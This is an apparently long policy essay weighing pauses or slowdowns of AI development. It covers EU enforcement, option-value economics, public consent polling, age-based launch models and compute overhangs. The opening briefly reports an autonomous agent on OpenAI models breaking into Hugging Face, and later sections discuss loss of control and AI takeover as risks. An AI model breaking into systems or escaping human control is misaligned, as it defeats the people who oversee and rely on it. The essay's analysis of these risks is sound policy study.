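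The EU gained new powers to enforce its AI Act just after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The EU AI Act's stand-alone high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment published nine days before then delayed them by 16 months, the National Law Review reports. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to countries being slow to set up national authorities. American states are also leaving time between passing a law and applying it. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January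 2027, and audits under an Illinois law start in 2028.

Two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and its enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. If the length of task that AI systems can finish doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, so it would grow from one hour to 64 hours. At a fifth of that pace, it would grow to about 2.3 hours, and tests written at the start would still be roughly suitable.

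The EU took five years to build an office that can now respond in weeks, and it won't have to build it again. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A delay that gave other governments time to build similar offices would leave something useful behind even if alignment research had stalled.

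The postponement of the high-risk rules is a reason not to expect too much from extra time. Legislators had allowed two years to prepare, and the standards still weren't ready. If a pause made AI seem less urgent, governments might miss the next deadline too.

### Waiting when a mistake can't be undone

Economists argue that waiting before an irreversible decision can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the decision safer in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. If waiting reveals whether the project is a good idea, then waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

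A simplified version of the derivation in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows where this value comes from. Let *B* be the net benefit of having the technology in all later years, which nobody knows yet, and let never having it count as zero. The value of learning *B* before deciding is

E[max(0, *B*)] − max(0, E[*B*])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they decide after learning *B*, and the second is what they can expect if they decide before. The difference is never negative, because people who know more can always make the same choice they would have made anyway.

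Suppose *B* has an 80% chance of being +10 and a 20% chance of being −30, so its expected value is 2. Suppose also that having the technology a year earlier is worth another 3.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Wait a year, learn *B*, launch only if it is good | 80% × 10 = 8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 2 |
| Wait a year, learn *B*, launch whatever it is | 2 |

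In the second row, waiting is the best choice even though the technology is no safer after the year, which contradicts the strong claim. As with tests during a late pause, the benefit depends on getting useful information and being able to stay stopped if the news is bad. The last row applies for anyone who thinks that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and there waiting loses 3 and gains nothing.

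Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If having the technology a year earlier were worth 7 instead of 3, launching now would be worth 9 and would be the better choice.

### A technology that spreads through the economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology like AI that industries adopt one by one. It raises economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the initial probability is *μ*₀, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of *λ* a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

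*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀)

In the paper's example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology could never switch back. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the industries where the technology could do the least harm. The last industries should adopt it after about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and after almost 60 if it adds 1.8. By the paper's formula, the first industries should adopt it after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one, so a more powerful technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every industry.

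A faster-growing technology calls for more caution because the possible damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until it looks safer.

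They offer the figures as a simple illustration, and the damage in the model is lost output, which is very different from extinction. The long delays also depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few of them use the technology, which may not be true of AI.

### Learning from systems in use

The main objection to a delay for the sake of institutions is that they learn mostly from systems people are using. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model with two periods in which only use reveals harm, and wider use is more likely to reveal it. Let *b* be the benefit of full use in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, and *δ* the weight people give to the second period. If people can stop once they discover harm, they should adopt fully when its probability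 is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the threshold is 39%, compared with 25% if there were nothing to learn, so the chance to learn justifies taking a bigger risk. If people can't stop, full use from the start is best only when the probability of harm is below *b*/[(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*], or about 15%.

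The objection is therefore strong when an agency can switch off the faulty system, such as one that processes benefit claims, but weak for a superintelligence that nobody can withdraw.

Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) had already made the same distinction, between learning that requires development and learning that doesn't. An oil company drills to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study what drilling would destroy before any drilling begins. Which kind of learning applies is a factual question. How much development is needed to get the information is also a factual question, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

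A pause on more capable systems would not stop this kind of learning, because people would keep using existing ones. Companies would find new uses for GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals, some of those uses would go wrong, and regulators could investigate. Regulators might even learn more than they would without a pause. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, then by the time an agency has spent a year studying how a model behaves in use, the newest systems can do tasks eight times as long. During a pause, the agency's findings would still describe the most capable systems available. A slowdown would keep some of this advantage and also give regulators somewhat stronger systems to learn from. A ban on using AI would be much more open to Gans's objection.

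But years of experience with AI systems that can't take over provide only indirect evidence about one that can, so the reply to the objection is more convincing for fraud, hacking and unemployment than for loss of control.

### Hardening society against misuse

Institutions could use a delay to work on adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Society can make a harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards.

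Institutions can prepare for harm from AI in ways that would help whether or not anyone knew how to align a superintelligence. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing secrets. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers so that a thief doesn't know which to believe. For attacks on power or water supplies, Bernardi and colleagues suggest spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

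Controls on AI developers become less effective against misuse as capabilities get cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly see the capability coming. Defenders should use it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power companies improve their security.

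A pause can give defenders more time to prepare if it starts early enough. Suppose experts predict in 2027 that the best models will have a certain hacking ability in 2028 and that anyone will be able to use it in 2030. Defenders then have three years. If they need five, a two-year pause before the ability appears gives them enough time. A pause that starts in 2029 would help much less, because the ability would already exist and developers would keep finding cheaper ways to reproduce it.

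Slower progress also means fewer threats at once. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and superintelligence all arrive within a few years. If the same group of experts needs two years to deal with each new threat, and one arrives every year, they will have dealt with only three of the first six after six years. If a threat arrives every two years instead, the experts can keep up.

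Defenders also need good AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up work on vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and convert old, vulnerable software into more secure forms. A pause would deny defenders stronger models, so its benefit depends partly on how much they can do with the ones they have. It is also hard to say how much safer a year of preparation would make people. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes how researchers might measure a society's ability to cope with advanced AI, but it does not provide an estimate.

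### Job loss and concentrated power

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, its essay argues that slower development would reduce mass job loss and concentration of power, and give governments more time to make policy.

The speed of change matters a great deal for jobs. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. An AI system that replaced 20% of jobs in two years would remove them four times as fast as people retire. If the same loss were spread over ten years, retirement could in principle absorb all of it, though many of the people retiring would be in occupations that AI had not replaced. A pause followed by progress at the old speed would only postpone the problem, unless governments used the pause to set up retraining or income support, neither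 of which depends on alignment research.

A delay could make power more or less concentrated. The AI Futures Project wants several companies in several countries to develop AI slowly and in the open, which would make it harder for any one of them to dominate. But Carlsmith warns that international restraint tends to centralise control over AI development. He expects most other AI risks to strengthen the case for restraint, but is unsure whether the risk of concentrated power does. Alignment progress doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because a would-be dictator would benefit from AI systems that reliably obey.

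### Loss of control

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues include the risk that people lose control gradually, by leaving more and more decisions to AI systems. Institutions probably have more influence in that case. A government could require, for example, that officials keep the power and skills to overrule such a system.

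To prevent a sudden AI takeover, institutions depend mostly on what researchers develop. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of loss of control. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines. If an alignment method works, the office can use these powers to make companies adopt it. In the earlier example, raising the chance that a developer adopts a good method from 20% to 80% lowered misalignment risk by 24 percentage points. If the method had only cut the risk from 50% to 45%, the same increase in adoption would have lowered it by 3 points.

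When no alignment method works well enough, a regulator with good tests can still refuse to approve the next system (see the second row of the table on waiting). But this keeps people safe only while the refusal lasts.

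## Public deliberation and consent

A regulator that can refuse to approve an AI system needs a rule about how much risk is acceptable. Some people want to use a delay to give the public a say in choosing that rule. They offer two independent reasons.

One reason to use the time for wider public discussion is that it may lead to better decisions. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, expects that involving the public would bring AI closer to what society wants and make people less anxious about it. The other reason is that people have a right to a say in a danger that others impose on them, even if the decision turns out no better. Bostrom's comparison with surgery illustrates the difference. A patient's knowledge of their symptoms may help the surgeon choose the right operation, but the surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the patient has nothing useful to add.

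If only the first reason is sound, a year of deliberation is worth the wait only if it lowers the risk enough. If the second reason is also sound, the year may be worthwhile even if the risk stays the same. The strong claim that delay is worth nothing without alignment progress is based only on the probability of catastrophe, so it leaves out this possible benefit.

The argument from consent goes back to at least 2023, when Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* objected that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone that AGI should exist. *The perpetual technological cage* adds that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

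Consent is harder to apply to a population than to a patient. If everyone had to agree, a single person could block superintelligence forever, or block a delay. Any workable form of public consent has to let a majority or a representative body decide, and so impose the result on people who disagree.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement's signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national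 security adviser Susan Rice.

Only the first condition is about alignment. If researchers solved alignment and the public still objected, the ban would continue. Stuart Russell, another signatory, describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the condition of public support. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further than either condition and calls superintelligence completely unnecessary.

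The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how large a majority would be enough. A poll that the institute commissioned suggests how the two conditions are related. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* reports the answers of 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first read a description of "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with enormous benefits according to its proponents and extreme risks according to its critics. 64% thought that it should never be developed, or only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. That includes 30% who chose never, so about 34% would accept it after such confirmation. Another 16% were content with normal business development or wanted it as quickly as possible.

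If proof of safety won over all of the 34%, about half of adults would support development and 30% would still oppose it. Without such proof, support stays at 16%. So consent seems to depend on alignment progress for about a third of the public.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the institute's poll showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's report, says that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% includes roughly 11% who would accept normal business development, and people with no clear view.

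### What people tell pollsters

Americans have told pollsters for years that they don't want superintelligence. In a poll Vox reported in 2023, 63% of 1,118 people said regulation should actively prevent it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters in an October 2026 poll opposed companies building it.

Pollsters have recently asked mostly about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said the pace of AI development in the US was too fast, about a quarter said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026),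 but 16% said they weren't sure, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. In mid-September, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) for Politico. Irtafax reports that between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 Americans from the same week, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China. A majority for slowing down may therefore disappear when the question mentions a rival.

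People usually answer polls without deliberating. Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those who scored highest, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This suggests a better-informed public might be more cautious. However, 46% of those who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group.

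When the poll asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, closely followed by national regulators. Political parties would have trouble filling this role because 39% of Labow's respondents trusted neither main party to handle AI well. Many people might accept a decision by independent experts as legitimate without wanting to take part in it.

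### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people who roughly resemble the population to hear from experts, discuss a subject and make recommendations. In Ireland, 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. They asked for strong legislation and regulation but called AI a defining opportunity for the country, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

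EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the 40 members of a Swiss assembly in November 2025 made 20 proposals, on subjects such as education, help for people changing careers, labels for human-made work and cybercrime. Exercises like this show that ordinary people can agree on proposals about AI within a few months. They reveal little about what people would decide on superintelligence, because the proposals mostly concern everyday uses of AI.

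It is hard to find a government that changed course because of a public deliberation on AI. A Belgian panel produced nine messages for the country's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, but Missions Publiques notes in the panel's report that the presidency had already concluded negotiations on the AI Act. Some deliberations have mainly led to calls for more. Irish Legal News reports in *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* that an Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly among its 85 recommendations on AI. A one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh led to similar advice, according to Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

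*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. Its independence might make people trust it, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a hundred randomly selected Americans spend three months learning about AI, then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of them. The proposal concerns how models behave, not when companies may build them, but a government could make approval of a large training run depend on a similar assembly.

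Even with three months of preparation, a national assembly could probably reach a decision within a year. Deliberation therefore justifies a short delay more easily than a ten-year one, unless people need years of experience with AI before they can judge it.

### Deciding whether to build it at all

Some people think the main use of the time is to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Vox quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who finds it strange that people talk about being careful with AGI instead of saying that nobody needs it.

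*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes a November post in which US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, still in committee, would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working. In November, voters also approved about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, but Landes attributes these mainly to concern about electricity bills, noise and infrastructure.

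Carlsmith replies that permanent refusal won't be an option, because restraint becomes harder to enforce over time. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years. Even if a ban slowed algorithmic research to a quarter of that pace, the requirement would fall 13-fold in ten years and about 180-fold in twenty, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller projects.

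A vote never to build superintelligence would then only delay it until somebody breaks the ban. The delay could still be worthwhile, since Carlsmith thinks even temporary restraint can make a significant difference. There would also be reason to continue alignment research after the vote, because the people who get round a ban are unlikely to be the most careful developers and may have only the safety methods that already exist.

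Bostrom has the opposite worry, that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence carries this danger, because its ban stays in place until both of its conditions are met, and neither has a deadline. Both worries could prove right, since a ban that failed after 40 years would still have lasted for the rest of many people's lives.

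### Who gains and who loses from waiting

People who die during a delay may not have agreed to it. Bostrom argues that old and sick people have less time to wait for a safer AI launch, and that people with a poor quality of life have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. If they consider only their own interests, both groups should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

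His formula can show how much people of different ages would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Suppose the yearly chance of death is 0.1% at age 30 and doubles every nine years, which is roughly right for a rich country. Suppose also that the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. As before, each person should wait until the risk falls to (*m* − *m*₁)/(*m* + *s*), but *m*, their own yearly chance of death, now rises with age.

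| Age today | Chance of dying this year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | about 23 years |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 14 years |
| 70 | 2.2% | about 6.5 years |
| 80 | 4.7% | about 3 years |
| 90 | 10% | none |

A ten-year pause would be too short for the 50-year-old and too long for the 70-year-old.

Quality of life matters as well. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, Bostrom's rule is that launching is better for a person when the risk is below

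1 − (*q*₀ / *q*₁) × (*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the 33% threshold would rise to 87% for someone whose life also became five times as good. Poor countries have younger populations, which might seem to give their people more time to wait. But Bostrom says people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

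Some ethical views give extra weight to the worst-off. If the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left, this favours an earlier launch. If they are the people who haven't yet lived about 70 years, as on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it favours the young and a significantly longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people value further life. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

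People's stated preferences don't follow Bostrom's pattern. In the Bryson Gillette poll, opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older than supporters. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy in households earning under $50,000 a year but wasn't among the top three in richer ones.

Age differences may also depend on the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that under-30s in the AP-NORC poll were more worried about the speed of AI development than people over 60. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of under-30s thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But neither question was about when to launch superintelligence.

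Bostrom expects people's stated preferences to differ from their self-interest, because they disagree about the danger, care about their grandchildren or misjudge what is good for them. This may explain the polls, but it doesn't justify hurrying on behalf of the old and poor. If consent matters in itself, it depends on what people agree to, even if a model implies they should want something else. The Public First poll covered only rich countries, so it can't show whether people in poorer ones would accept more risk for an earlier launch.

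### If alignment never advances

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. If alignment research made no progress during years of public deliberation, even unanimous support couldn't lift the ban, because the scientific condition would remain unmet. Deliberation could still help the ban last, since voters who understood the reasons for it might be less willing to grant a company an exemption. However, enforcing the ban for decades could concentrate power.

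Without the scientific condition, the public could choose to take the risk. If the risk stayed at 50%, Bostrom's model and the death rates above imply that nearly everyone over 35 would gain from launching at once. If it stayed at 95%, people under about 64 would gain from waiting, because they are unlikely to die soon. Older people would still gain from launching at once. These results consider only how long people themselves would live, and the polls suggest that few people would vote on that basis.

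For someone who values consent in itself, launching an AI system after the public voted for it would be less wrong than a company launching it alone, even though the chance of catastrophe would be the same. But young children and future generations couldn't vote, and people who voted against the launch would face the same danger as everyone else. If the majority voted against launching, people would avoid the danger only while the ban held.

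## Unused chips and algorithms that accumulate during a delay

A ban on training more capable AI systems doesn't by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. If chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may make several years of progress almost at once when the ban ends, using everything that has accumulated. This accumulated potential is called an overhang. The improvements also mean that anyone who secretly breaks the ban needs fewer and fewer chips to catch up with the leaders.

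### How an overhang builds up

Better chips and better algorithms multiply each other's effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If a developer has twice as many chips and its algorithms need a third as much compute, it has six times the effective compute.

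Let *h* and *a* be the factors by which available chips and algorithmic efficiency grow each year, and let *u* be the yearly growth in the effective compute that developers actually use. If there is no overhang at the start, after *T* years it is

(*h* × *a* / *u*)^*T*

If nobody is allowed to train a larger system, *u* is 1 and every improvement adds to the overhang. Stopping chip production lowers *h* to 1, or slightly less as chips wear out. But even if a tenth of all chips failed each year, the overhang would keep growing as long as algorithms improved by more than 11% a year.

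A delay shrinks an overhang only if developers take up unused capacity faster than new capacity arrives. Suppose a developer could already assemble ten times the effective compute it uses today, and no new chips or algorithms arrived. If it doubled the effective compute it used every year, it would reach that limit in a little over three years.

### Three policies compared

Suppose that chips for the largest training runs normally double every year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows sixfold. Suppose also that a dangerous system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Without restraint, developers could build it in 3.9 years. The table compares three policies that each last three years, after which growth returns to normal:

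| Policy | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Jump available afterwards | Dangerous system possible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 8 times | 27 times | none | 3.9 years |
| Halt to training only | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times | 3.9 years |
| Halt to training and chip production | none | 27 times | 27 times | 5.0 years |
| Slowdown to a third of the normal pace, using new chips as they arrive | 2 times | 3 times | none | 5.9 years |

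The halt to training alone doesn't delay this system, but it gives researchers only ten months to study the systems leading up to it, instead of nearly four years. In practice there would be some delay, because a much larger model takes months to train and test. The halt would also delay any system that developers could otherwise have built within the three years.

The slowdown does better than the halts mainly because it also slows algorithmic research. If it slowed only chip production, the dangerous system would be possible after 4.6 years. A halt to training and chip production that slowed algorithmic research as much would prevent the system for 6.2 years and leave only a threefold jump. The choice between a halt and a slowdown therefore matters less than whether the policy covers chips and algorithms as well as training.

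### Why scarce chips slow the transition

Chips matter most once AI systems reach human level, because they determine how many copies a developer can run and how large a successor it can train. Suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes another 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. If new chips and algorithms increase effective compute at the normal rate, a developer that has a 216-fold overhang when it reaches human-level AI would need ten months to reach superintelligence, while one with no overhang would need nearly four years.

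AI systems that do research could shorten both times by improving algorithms faster. Epoch AI describes a common model of this feedback, in which doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks many of them underestimate how fast algorithms improve, which makes *r* too low, but also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes it too high. The post's author expects a shortage of compute to slow progress strongly, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

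Some algorithms also help more when a developer has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the design behind current language models, to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A large stock of idle chips could therefore make existing algorithms more valuable as soon as a pause ended, and the jump would be larger than the table indicates.

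### The case for using up the slack now

Some people conclude that not pausing is safer. If developers use every new chip immediately, no overhang builds up, and later progress can go no faster than chips and algorithms improve. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts sets out the argument that if people knew a pause would end in a burst of catch-up growth, it might be better to keep going and hope that a shortage of compute keeps progress smooth. The forum commenter who imagined GPT-3 arriving in 2010 made a similar argument.

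In the example above, this is a good argument against halting only training, which causes a large jump and no delay. It doesn't work against the slowdown, which avoids a jump and delays the dangerous system by two years.

Rapid progress can also increase the supply of chips, because profits from AI products fund new factories and data centres. If uninterrupted progress caused the supply to triple every year instead of doubling, the dangerous system would be possible after 3.1 years instead of 3.9. Progress would be smooth but faster, leaving less time for safety research at every stage.

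### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies by examining several hundred graphs. The graphs came from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and one with 21 case studies of technical progress. An overhang would show up as steady growth, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the old trend.

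The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again. Few people were trying to break it, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

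Optical cables show the pattern expected from an overhang more clearly, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since the next design needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also had slow periods that ended when engineers found new designs. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that its cost suddenly fell. LessWrong readers discussing *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but navies grow mostly because of the international situation.

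AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced it the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Investors and skilled people also leave a field when its future seems uncertain, and the people are slow to return. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's main input. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would weaken the incentive to improve them, whereas demand from makers of record-breaking cars did not affect the incentive to improve jet engines.

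AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. This seems right, but its evidence from several hundred graphs is weaker than it sounds. Only a technology with an externally imposed pause and a fast-improving input could have shown an overhang, and AI Impacts doesn't count how many technologies met both conditions. The reasons it gives also apply best to a long, well-enforced pause. If a treaty collapsed after two years because governments wanted to race again, investors would probably return quickly and the chips would still be there.

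### How long before someone else catches up?

Even if nobody lifts the pause, better algorithms help anyone who is secretly breaking it. Suppose the leaders stop, and another developer has a fraction *f* of their compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* every year, the second developer draws level after

ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

years. Each tenfold cut in that developer's compute adds the same amount of time, so reducing its share from 10% to 1% doubles the wait.

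The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith uses comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They treated each year of better algorithms as if it made the model and its training data larger. If *N* is the number of adjustable values in a model and *D* the amount of data, the effective amounts after *t* years are

*N*e^(*αt*) and *D*e^(*βt*)

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(*α* + *β*) a year, which they estimate at about 2.8. Their data ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

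Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *b* measures the quality of a model's algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

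*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, gives a much higher figure. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That compute fell by a factor of about 60 a year by a weighted average of the trends, and by a factor of 16 by the median.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to catch up with 10% of the leader's compute | With 1% |
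|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

All these figures are very uncertain. The 2024 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so a developer with 10% of the compute would wait between 1.4 and 3.9 years for better algorithms to make up the difference. The 2025 range runs from no improvement to 50 times a year, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate *k*. Epoch AI's 80% interval is 2 to 50 times.

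The lower figures still have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that give halving times of six to eight months, but one is a guess by Amodei and another is based on the price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

### Which estimate applies to a pause?

The MIRI figure measures how quickly others can repeat what a leader has already done. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes this from progress at the frontier. Followers know that a capability is possible, and they can use distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs). In one of the post's examples, which closely matches the 10% case, the Chinese developer Qwen released a model that beat one of its own from seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training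 compute.

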